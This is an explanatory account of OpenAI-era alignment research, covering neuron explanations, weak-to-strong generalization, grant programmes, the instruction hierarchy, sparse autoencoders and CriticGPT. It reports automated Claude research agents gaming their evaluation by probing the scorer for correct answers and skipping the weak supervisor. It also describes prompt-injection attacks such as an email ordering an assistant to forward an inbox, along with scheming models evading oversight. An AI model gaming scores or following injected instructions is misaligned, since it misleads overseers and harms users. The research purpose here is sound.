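Correlation tests whether an explanation predicts when a neuron is active, but not whether it captures what the neuron does for the model. The researchers had a second score for that:

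ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average)

D(predicted) is how much GPT-2's output changes when GPT-4's predictions replace the neuron's real activations. D(average) is how much it changes when the neuron's average activation replaces the real ones. The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. This test takes a lot of computation, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found a reasonable substitute.

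Most explanations scored badly. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, but most of those neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than ones written by people. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when a stronger model wrote the explanations. Scores fell sharply when the model being explained was larger, which is a serious problem for a method meant for the largest models.

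Neurons are hard to explain partly because many respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. The researchers therefore also looked for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain. In one layer, these combinations scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for single neurons.

Even the highest-scoring explanations were unreliable. Roughly 1,700 explanations, about 0.6% of the total, had scored at least 0.8, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of them. When an explanation implied that a neuron would respond to a word or phrase, the neuron did so 64% of the time. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday. The explanations also covered only half of the text that the neurons responded to. Among those tested,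 explanations with higher scores were not more accurate.

Huang and colleagues traced the problem to how OpenAI chose its test passages. Each score came from ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five picked at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but only a passage containing "2001" would expose the mistake. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages have about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵) of including one.

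They also tested whether GPT-2 used the neurons as the explanations implied. If a neuron represents years, replacing its activation while the model completes "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer. They found no evidence that GPT-2 used the neurons this way.

OpenAI had listed similar limitations itself, and Leike told both podcasts that single neurons were probably the wrong thing to explain. He valued the project as a small example of turning computing power into alignment research. Nobody would have hired people to write 300,000 explanations, but a model could write and score them all, and researchers could then try to raise the scores. But automation makes an unreliable score more dangerous, because researchers who optimize for it may produce explanations that score higher without being better. OpenAI had measured the same effect in its earlier work on reward models.

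Nick Cammarata had the initial idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons, and William Saunders devised the scoring method. Saunders and Jeff Wu, who had also worked together on self-critique, led the project. By December 2024, Atkinson and Feucht were calling OpenAI's interpretability team "departed but not forgotten".

### How much research AI does now

Leike wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. If people's time is the bottleneck, automating half of the work lets a researcher produce twice as much, automating 99% allows 100 times as much, and automating 99.9% allows 1,000 times as much.

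OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely by type of work, with 79% success at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

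This is a large improvement since GPT-4, and the success rate doubled in seven months. It is still well short of Leike's target, and his timetable had the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. However, the two figures measure different things. An agent can save people a lot of time even if it fails at half of its tasks. If it succeeds at nearly all of them, it may be doing only the tasks that people thought to give it.

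OpenAI's figures also cover its research in general. In 2023 Leike expected the wider field to automate machine-learning experiments whatever his team did. He thought his team should automate the parts specific to alignment, such as deciding which experiments would improve scalable oversight, and above all make sure that people could trust the results. In January 2026 he reported that Claude was writing nearly all of the research code at Anthropic but that scalable oversight had barely advanced, which fits his prediction. A developer cannot tell from an agent's success rate on research tasks whether it would slip a hidden flaw into a safety method, the danger the plan was meant to address.

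### The Superalignment Fast Grants

On 14 December 2023, the day it published *Weak-to-strong generalization*, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. According to OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI preferred to pay the computing money directly to students so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it.

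OpenAI intended the programme to bring new people into the field. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. It advised them to keep applications short and explain concretely what they planned to do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk previewing the team's first paper, Burns (2023) had mentioned more than $2 million in prize money, which OpenAI then moved into the grants.

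OpenAI funded 50 of the 2,700 proposals it received, fewer than one in fifty. If it spent the full $10 million, the average award was $200,000. The number of applicants suggests that a lack of money limited research outside the companies more than a lack of interested people did, although many of the proposals may have been weak.

OpenAI did not say in its announcement how much of the money was its own. A commenter under a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, but OpenAI has not confirmed this in its published terms. The split affects how much credit the company deserves. Schmidt could have funded alignment research through someone else, so if the commenter is right, OpenAI's contribution to that half was its staff's judgment about which projects to support and the publicity its name attracted.

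Recipients had few obligations. They sent OpenAI a short, private email each quarter and agreed to make their results public, as their own work, at the end of the grant. Outsiders who want to know what the $10 million achieved therefore have to look for OpenAI's name in the acknowledgements of individual papers, and even then they cannot easily tell which would have existed without the grant.

The team that ran the programme did not last as long as the fellowships. OpenAI's list of contributors to the grants includes Leike, Sutskever, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and William Saunders. Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, five months after the announcement, and OpenAI then dissolved the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*. The company had planned to invite recipients to a shared Slack workspace and hold office hours with its researchers,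 support that a reorganisation could disrupt more easily than money already awarded. It had also hoped to continue the fellowship if the first year went well.

### OpenAI's outside funding in 2026

OpenAI has continued to fund outside research, though it now leaves some funding decisions to others. In 2026 it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company does not influence which projects are selected, and its money pays for more of the proposals that experts have already reviewed.

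| | Superalignment Fast Grants | The Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the projects | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
| Total funding | $10 million, with Eric Schmidt | More than £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI |
| Size of awards | $100,000 to $2 million, and $150,000 fellowships | Usually £50,000 to £1 million |
| Projects funded | 50 | 60 in the first round |

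Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* gives the figure of 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI's $7.5 million is less than the total Fast Grants budget, but it may be more than OpenAI's own share of that budget if the claim about Schmidt Futures is right.

The two programmes also support different research. The Fast Grants' priorities were mostly the Superalignment team's own, including weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability and scalable oversight. This let outsiders build on the team's work, but if the team had chosen the wrong approach, many of the grants would have funded the same mistake. The Alignment Project covers fields such as game theory, cryptography and cognitive science. OpenAI now argues that independent researchers should pursue ideas that do not fit any company's plans, in case today's main methods stop working as AI advances.

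In April 2026 OpenAI also announced a new fellowship for outside safety researchers. Its priorities include serious misuse and "agentic oversight", which means supervising systems that carry out many steps on their own, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026). Ronan Farrow, whose investigation of OpenAI had just appeared in The New Yorker, drew attention to the timing. He and his co-author had asked to interview the company's researchers on existential safety, and a representative had replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing."

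## Weak-to-strong generalization, December 2023

The Superalignment team's first paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, addressed the problem that people who supervise AI much smarter than themselves will sometimes give it wrong feedback. No such AI existed in 2023, so Burns and colleagues used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the smarter AI.

A large model trained on a small model's labels might learn to repeat the small model's mistakes. In weak-to-strong generalization, the large model instead outperforms the small one. The researchers hoped for this because a model that can write complicated code probably already has some notion of whether the code does what the user asked. In that case, the small model's labels only need to indicate the task, not teach the large model how to do it.

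### The experiment

For each task, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for half of the data. This weak supervisor then labelled the other half, and the researchers fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tuned a copy of the large model on correct labels and used its accuracy as the ceiling for the student's.

Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

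gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or half, of the gap. A student scores 0 if it does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. In a talk at OpenAI in February 2024, Burns and Pavel Izmailov gave an example in which a GPT-2-level model got about 62% and GPT-4 about 90%, so a student would need about 76% to recover half the gap.

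All the models had the same general design and pretraining data as GPT-4, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. None had been trained with RLHF. The researchers developed their methods without using the full-size GPT-4 or about half of the language tasks, which reduced the risk of tuning the methods to the final evaluation.

### Language, chess and ChatGPT's reward data

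The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as science, ethics and common sense, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions. For chess, a model had to find the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess. The third task used comparisons from the training of ChatGPT's reward models, and the model had to predict which of two replies a person had preferred.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
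|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Share rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% when the two models were close in size | Share fell |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing. On chess, however, fine-tuning on labels from very weak supervisors made some students play worse than before.

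The poor result on reward modelling matters most for OpenAI's own methods, because RLHF depends on a reward model. Burns and colleagues could not explain why this task was so much harder than the others. They first wrote that simple RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work, but changed this to "may scale poorly" in the version for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The experiment supports the weaker wording better, since it covered only reward model training, not the reinforcement learning that follows.

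### Letting the student disagree

A student with unlimited data and training time would copy its supervisor exactly and recover none of the performance gap between them. The researchers saw early signs of this in reward modelling. When the gap was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on reward modelling and 15 more on the language tasks. But finding that moment required correct labels, which people supervising a superhuman model would not have.

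The researchers' most successful remedy was a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own judgment:

loss = CE(f(x), (1 − α) f_w(x) + α f̂(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability that the answer to question x is yes, f_w(x) is the supervisor's probability, and f̂(x) is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a prediction is from its target. The weight α rose from 0 over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

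Suppose the supervisor assigns "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student assigns it 0.8, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825. Ordinary training would have pulled the student's probability down to 0.3, but the confidence loss raises it slightly.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 trained this way with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students, and it didn't help with reward modelling. It is also hard to use on tasks with many possible answers, because the researchers set the rounding threshold so that half of the student's answers in each batch counted as yes.

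### Smaller steps and more reading

Another method used models of intermediate size. A small model labelled data for a slightly larger one, which labelled data for the next, and so on up to the largest. Alignment researchers had proposed this kind of bootstrapping for years, and Jan Leike's plan for automated researchers relied on it. The team tested it with two intermediate models. On chess, where students had struggled when they were much larger than their supervisors, accuracy kept rising with the size of the student. In early experiments, bootstrapping improved results on language tasks only a little and did not improve reward modelling.

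For reward modelling, the researchers instead tried unsupervised fine-tuning. To make the subject more familiar to the student before training it on weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of ChatGPT conversations and all the candidate replies, good and bad, without showing it which ones people had preferred. This raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the researchers gave the ceiling model the same extra training. Adding ideal stopping brought the total to 30–40%, but that figure again depends on correct labels. People or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the text may also have given the student information that a weak supervisor could not supply.

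Many other ideas failed, including dropout, averaging a model's weights over training, and having the student rephrase the questions. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident in helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

### Would people's mistakes be as easy to ignore?

One of Burns and colleagues' two main doubts about their analogy was that a small model's errors may differ from a person's. Larger students agreed less often with their supervisor's mistakes, despite being trained to match its labels, so large models seem to be bad at imitating small ones. But a superhuman model that has read an enormous amount of human writing may be very good at imitating people.

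The researchers tested how much the kind of supervisor mistake matters while keeping the number of mistakes the same. When they flipped labels at random, students could not predict the errors and became much more accurate than the labels. Students hardly improved on a supervisor whose reasoning they could reproduce exactly. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into each question so that the student could copy it. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

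This is the most worrying result in the paper. A future model might predict a human labeller's answer almost as easily as if it were written in the question, and the good results on language tasks would then be weak evidence of how that model would generalize.

The other doubt was that the models may have seen the tested skills demonstrated in pretraining. GPT-4's training text probably contained science questions much like those in the experiment, with good answers written by people. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning, which suggests this knowledge was easy to draw out. Superhuman skills may be harder to draw out, because nobody has written text showing how a superhuman expert answers questions.

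A small experiment with images partly addressed this. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled photographs to train a stronger vision model that had previously learned from images without any labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the stronger model 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%, so the stronger model recovered about 42% of the gap on a task it had never seen people perform. But the task was still to name everyday objects, which people can do well.

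### Objections from outside the team

At the February 2024 talk, an audience member suggested that a weak teacher must eventually run out of useful feedback, leaving more and more places where a dangerous model could hide harmful code. Izmailov answered that people would be drawing out a concept of harmful code that the model had already learned, rather than teaching it one, and that some concepts may be clear enough to draw out even with imperfect labels.

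Another questioner worried about the confidence loss, which encourages a strong model to favour its own answers over its supervisor's. Burns replied that the goal was for a weaker supervisor to communicate the desired behaviour to a stronger model, such as reporting truthfully whether a statement is true. This doesn't fully answer the objection. The loss improves accuracy when the strong model disagrees because it knows better, but it would equally reinforce a model that disagreed because it had different goals. The paper sets this possibility aside by assuming that pretrained models will be very intelligent but will have no long-term goals of their own, and so will not be deceiving anyone when the training starts.

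In *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization*, Ansh considers what happens without that assumption. Researchers can test an oversight method by having an adversary train a model to undermine it. Ansh thinks this test is probably too harsh on many weak-to-strong methods, but finds it unclear how anyone could become confident that these methods work on a scheming model, one that secretly works against its developers. A commenter on the post expected some scalable oversight methods to pass the test, but no weak-to-strong methods. A scheming model could also behave well on every task that people can check and misbehave on the rest.

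Ansh would rather train models on difficult subjects where people can judge the work well, such as secure cryptography, and hope that the good behaviour carries over to alignment research. Models would then have to generalize between subjects of similar difficulty rather than from easy tasks to hard ones. One of OpenAI's experiments gives this preference some support. Models that learned from easy chess puzzles with correct answers did well on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than untrained models, and sometimes slightly worse.

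Leike shared part of the concern. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, he wrote that using the method on tasks nobody can check means taking a "leap of faith on generalization". He thought a superhuman model would probably recognize when people were taking that leap, and that this would be a natural time for it to turn on them. He preferred to use the method as one check among several, alongside scalable oversight and interpretability. Each additional check makes it harder for a model to lie consistently, and he hoped to make it too hard for even the best models.

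Researchers also disagree about whether the work counts as an alignment method. *Is weak to strong generalization an alignment technique*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests treating it as a model of the oversight problem that helps researchers develop and compare methods. On this view, the 2023 paper's lasting contribution is its experimental set-up and measure, and the confidence loss is just the first method to be tested with them. Later work has mostly used the paper this way.

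### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI, a research group, repeated the language experiments with models anyone can download. A Qwen1.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. On four of the 25 datasets, every model was nearly perfect, so there was no performance gap to recover. On the other 21, the Llama model always outperformed its supervisor.

The attempts to improve on ordinary training mostly failed. The researchers had the student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this produced no consistent gains. They also fitted simple classifiers to Llama's internal activity and used them to make predictions, to replace the weak labels, or to throw out the 10% of labels that looked most doubtful. All three uses of the classifiers did worse overall than ordinary weak-to-strong training.

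EleutherAI found only weak evidence that even the confidence loss helped. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the improvement was not significant in either of two statistical tests (p = 0.135 and p = 0.079). This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because EleutherAI estimated that its two models were in the size range where the confidence loss had made little difference in OpenAI's experiments too. OpenAI saw large gains only with a student model near the size of GPT-4. Few researchers outside the leading companies could fine-tune a model that large at the time, which is an argument for doing such research inside a company.

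EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training might already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. It also noted that results varied so much between tasks that developers would have to check whether a model had generalized correctly in each new setting, which requires a more reliable source of truth than the weak supervisor.

### Theory and experiments since 2024

Theorists have tried to work out when a student should outperform its weak teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. The weak model has to be fairly accurate and well calibrated, and the student must not train for so long that it learns the weak model's errors. The limit on training time is consistent with the drop in accuracy that OpenAI saw during training.

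The same paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.08 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.22. This would be useful because people can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. But they would first have to establish that the assumptions hold, since a student can also disagree with its teacher by making new errors.

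*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) studies human preferences, the area where OpenAI's results had been worst. Its method gives more weight to labels the weak model is confident about. In one test, a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned from 30% of the human comparisons in four online advice forums, then labelled the rest as training data for models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

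| Labels used to train the strong model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 53.9% |
| Weak model's labels | 55.8% |
| Weak model's labels, weighted by confidence | 56.6% |

The score comes from a separate preference model that compared the trained models' answers with those of a baseline. Models trained on the weak labels scored slightly higher than those trained on human labels, and weighting the weak labels added less than one point. No people judged the answers in this test, so the differences may partly reflect the preference model's biases.

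The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that only 2 to 20 people were working full-time on weak-to-strong generalization. Papers have continued to appear. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines the role of pretraining, and *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses critiques from weak models instead of simple labels.

### Claude as the researcher

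The largest reported gains came from Anthropic, where Leike now works. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues including Leike and his 2023 co-author Jan Hendrik Kirchner, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Their task was to raise the share of the performance gap that a 4-billion-parameter model recovered on chat preferences when supervised by a 0.5-billion-parameter one.

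Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. The agents reached 97% in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the people had fewer hours and were tuning known methods, but those differences can't fully explain such a large improvement. Giving each agent a different, vague starting point helped considerably. Without one, they soon converged on similar ideas.

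The agents also cheated. On mathematics problems, one ignored the weak supervisor and chose the most common answer, after finding that it was usually right. Others ran programs to see whether they worked, although the task was to learn this from the supervisor's labels. Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but the agents could submit without limit, so the 97% may still partly reflect repeated attempts at the same test.

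Results on new data are therefore more informative. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The second method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

The researchers then tried one method in Anthropic's production training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. It estimates how often the weak supervisor errs on different kinds of example, then uses these estimates and the strong model's own predictions to correct the labels. The method had recovered 78% of the gap in the original experiments, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attributed this to how they had elicited the model's predictions, which gave signals too weak to correct many labels. In its summary, Anthropic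 calls this the agents' "most effective" method, but the full account lists others that scored higher, so the best one may still be untested at that scale.

These results bear on Leike's hope of automating alignment research. The agents made rapid progress on a problem with a single score, which the researchers could calculate only because they had the correct labels. They would not have those labels with a superhuman model. Wen and colleagues chose the problem partly because a general solution would let people train agents to judge research that has no such score.

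Anthropic has since given its automated researchers a more practical task, retraining models to fix failures such as deception and sycophancy. In results from August 2026, the best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

### Use in OpenAI's products

Burns and colleagues reported no use of weak-to-strong generalization in an OpenAI product, either in the paper or in the company's announcement. They described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. In his talk, Burns said the team hoped the work would reach products as RLHF had. OpenAI could have used a related technique without publishing it. The clearest obstacle in 2023 was that the methods worked worst on ChatGPT's preference data, where a product would have needed them.

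"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" proposed the practical milestone of aligning GPT-4 to follow instructions using only GPT-3-level supervision. This would have made alignment cheaper by removing much of the human labelling, giving OpenAI a commercial reason to adopt the method, as there had been for RLHF.

The idea came from Burns. He had joined OpenAI from a doctorate at Berkeley, where he had studied how to find out what language models know without relying on human labels. Leike wrote that he probably would not have thought of it, though he and his colleagues quickly saw that it was worth pursuing. Burns might well have tried something similar at a university with smaller models. EleutherAI's experience suggests that he would have found the basic effect there but could easily have missed how much the confidence loss helps when the gap between the weak and strong models is very wide.

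## Safety methods published in 2024

This section describes five more safety methods that OpenAI's researchers published in 2024. The Superalignment team began work on three of them, which are meant to help people check models that are hard to check. Staff working on the safety of current products developed the other two, and OpenAI has documented using both in its o1 reasoning model.

| Method | Published | Who did the work | Purpose |
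|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction hierarchy | April | Product safety staff | Resist instructions from people the model should not obey |
| Sparse autoencoders on GPT-4 | June | Superalignment, interpretability | Find readable features inside the model |
| CriticGPT | June | Superalignment, scalable oversight | Help people find bugs in code |
| Prover-verifier games | July | Superalignment, "Games" team | Make solutions easy to check |
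| Deliberative alignment | December | Product safety staff and others | Apply written safety policies |

OpenAI had already dissolved the Superalignment team when its three papers appeared.

### The instruction hierarchy

An application built on a language model receives a system message from the developer that sets the rules, requests from the user, and text written by strangers that tools such as a web browser return. Models in early 2024 tended to treat instructions from all these sources as equally binding, which made them vulnerable to an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. For example, someone could send an email telling an AI assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the whole inbox, and the assistant might do it.

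Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared a model that gives all instructions equal authority to an operating system that lets every program run with full privileges. They ranked the system message highest, then the user, then text from tools. In their scheme, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher ones, ignore one that conflicts with them, and refuse if it cannot proceed otherwise. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but should not agree to sell a car for $1.

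The researchers generated the training data automatically. To teach the model to follow compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into three instructions and placed these at different levels. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text. They also used reinforcement learning to train a second model to write injections for web pages, rewarding it whenever it confused the target.

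The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on instruction-hierarchy examples and compared it with a copy that had the same training without those examples. Robustness improved most, by 63%, against attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34% against attacks deliberately left out of training, including jailbreaks and attempts to steal a password. In one test, a developer's message told the model to translate a text into Spanish, and the text was a command to run a function. The comparison model obeyed the command, while the new model translated it. The two models had comparable scores on general ability tests. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without any training, was much less effective.

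The new model refused too many harmless requests on two tests, one made up of questions about the system message and the other of requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues had designed both tests to provoke these refusals and did not expect users to notice the problem much. They had also simplified the training by teaching the model never to follow instructions it found while browsing or using a tool. That rule is safe for a chatbot looking up a basketball score, but bad for an agent whose user has asked it to follow an installation guide on a website.

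OpenAI used the method in o1. Developers can attach their own message to every prompt that reaches o1 through the API, which could have let them bypass its safeguards. According to the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI therefore trained the model on conflicts between system, developer and user messages, ranked in that order of priority. The table shows how often each model responded correctly.

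| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction conflicts with the developer's | 68% | 78% |
| Developer's instruction conflicts with the system message | 74% | 80% |
| Maths tutor, told by the system message not to reveal the answer | 33% | 95% |
| Maths tutor, told by the developer not to reveal the answer | 58% | 92% |
| User tries to extract a password | 85% | 100% |
| Developer tries to extract a forbidden phrase | 82% | 70% |

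The gains on the tutoring tests are large, but o1 still followed the wrong party's instructions in about a fifth of the plain conflicts, and an attacker can usually try more than once. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the hierarchy training from that of o1's reasoning, which gives it time to detect a trick.

*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits OpenAI's paper with the first training-based response to prompt injection, a vulnerability it describes as documented in nearly every setting where companies deploy language models. The 2026 paper extends the ranking of instructions to five levels and penalizes some violations more than others during training, so that a web page overriding a platform's safety rules counts as a worse failure than a violation lower in the ranking. Earlier published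 training methods had stopped at three or four levels and had not included severity in the training objective.

### Sparse autoencoders on GPT-4

In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain GPT-2's neurons. One obstacle was that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, used only to describe a model's internal activity in terms of features, which researchers hope will each have one meaning. It has a very large number of features but can use only a few at a time.

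Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. They recorded the model's state at a point five-sixths of the way through the network, where it is a long list of numbers for each token. The autoencoder compresses and rebuilds that list:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is GPT-4's state and b is a learned offset. W_enc gives every feature a score, TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_dec rebuilds the state from the remaining features. The loss is the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. Suppose four features stand for French, legal language, questions and anger, with scores of 6, 5, 1 and 0.5. If k is 2, the autoencoder has to rebuild the state from the French and legal language features alone, which it can do well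 only if each feature carries a lot of information.

Earlier sparse autoencoders penalized total activity instead of fixing the number of active features, k. The penalty needed careful tuning and pushed the values of all features towards zero, including the useful ones.

Large autoencoders also waste capacity, because many features stop activating during training and never recover. In one from Anthropic, only 12 million of 34 million features were still active. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest autoencoder by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and training dead features to predict the error left by the live ones.

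To find out how much the autoencoder missed, the researchers ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of its real internal state. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, where zero is the performance of a model whose internal state has been wiped out. Wiping it out does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so the 10% figure is more informative for safety work. The reconstruction lost much of what separates GPT-4 from a considerably weaker model, and a researcher looking for signs of deception could not assume that it had preserved them.

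Adding features reduces the autoencoder's reconstruction error, but with diminishing returns. The researchers fitted a formula for this error, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the average state. With 128 features active at a time, the formula gives an error of about 0.34 for an autoencoder with 131,000 features and 0.23 for one with 16.8 million. The predicted error never falls below about 0.18, however many features there are. Some of the activity may be noise, or may have a structure that this kind of autoencoder cannot represent. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

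An autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without learning features that people can interpret. Gao and colleagues therefore checked whether their autoencoders had found 61 concepts they expected, and larger autoencoders generally did better. Huang and colleagues had found that the 2023 scoring method gave high scores to overly broad explanations. One feature activated only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still scored highly. Gao and colleagues switched to a method that needs less computation. It describes each feature as a set of word patterns, then measures how often the patterns are right and how much of the feature's activity they cover. The patterns for one feature were right 97% of the time and covered 56% of its activity, while the figures for another were 6% and 5%.

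OpenAI released the code, a set of autoencoders for GPT-2, and a tool for browsing GPT-4's features. Six months later, the o1 system card presented reading a model's chain of thought as a more promising approach. It described activations as "large blocks of illegible numbers" that had so far yielded only simple concepts, and the chain of thought as far easier to read. This advantage depends on models writing their reasoning down, so tools that read activations become more important if newer models such as Astra do less of their reasoning in visible text.

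### CriticGPT

Labellers who train a chatbot to write code have to find the mistakes in its programs, and they miss many. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to help them. Given a question and an answer, CriticGPT quotes lines from the answer and explains possible errors in them. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function meant to open files only from a safe folder, and CriticGPT found that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check.

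In OpenAI's 2022 self-critique work, models learned to critique summaries by imitating people. OpenAI instead trained CriticGPT with RLHF on the kind of work ChatGPT did for its users, including code. This method relies on people to judge the critiques, which is difficult because they may not know whether the code has a bug, and many answers have no serious bug. Labellers may also prefer a critique for its style or fail to notice what it leaves out.

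The researchers solved this by paying contractors to insert bugs. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle mistake, explained it as if reviewing a colleague's work, and was supposed to confirm that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered code, knowing what a good one should mention. These rankings served as the human feedback for RLHF. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

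Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The human critics had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes did not know the software library involved.

The result on ChatGPT's own mistakes is more impressive, despite the lower figure, because the critic was trained on bugs similar to the inserted ones, while people had an advantage on ChatGPT's own mistakes since a labeller had already caught all of them. The researchers also estimated that a model with ordinary ChatGPT training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to miss as few inserted bugs as the critic.

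CriticGPT often complained about bugs that did not exist. A critic that makes more claims finds more real bugs and invents more false ones, so the researchers built in a way to adjust the balance. They had the model write 28 versions of each critique and chose the one with the highest value of:

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

For example, a short critique might score 2.0 and criticise two passages, while a long one scores 1.4 and criticises five. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique wins by 2.2 to 1.9, but raising the bonus to 0.3 makes the long one win by 2.9 to 2.6. Nobody knew which bonus would produce the best training data, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole labelling process for each one.

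Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. The resulting critiques were about as thorough as the model's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques people wrote alone.

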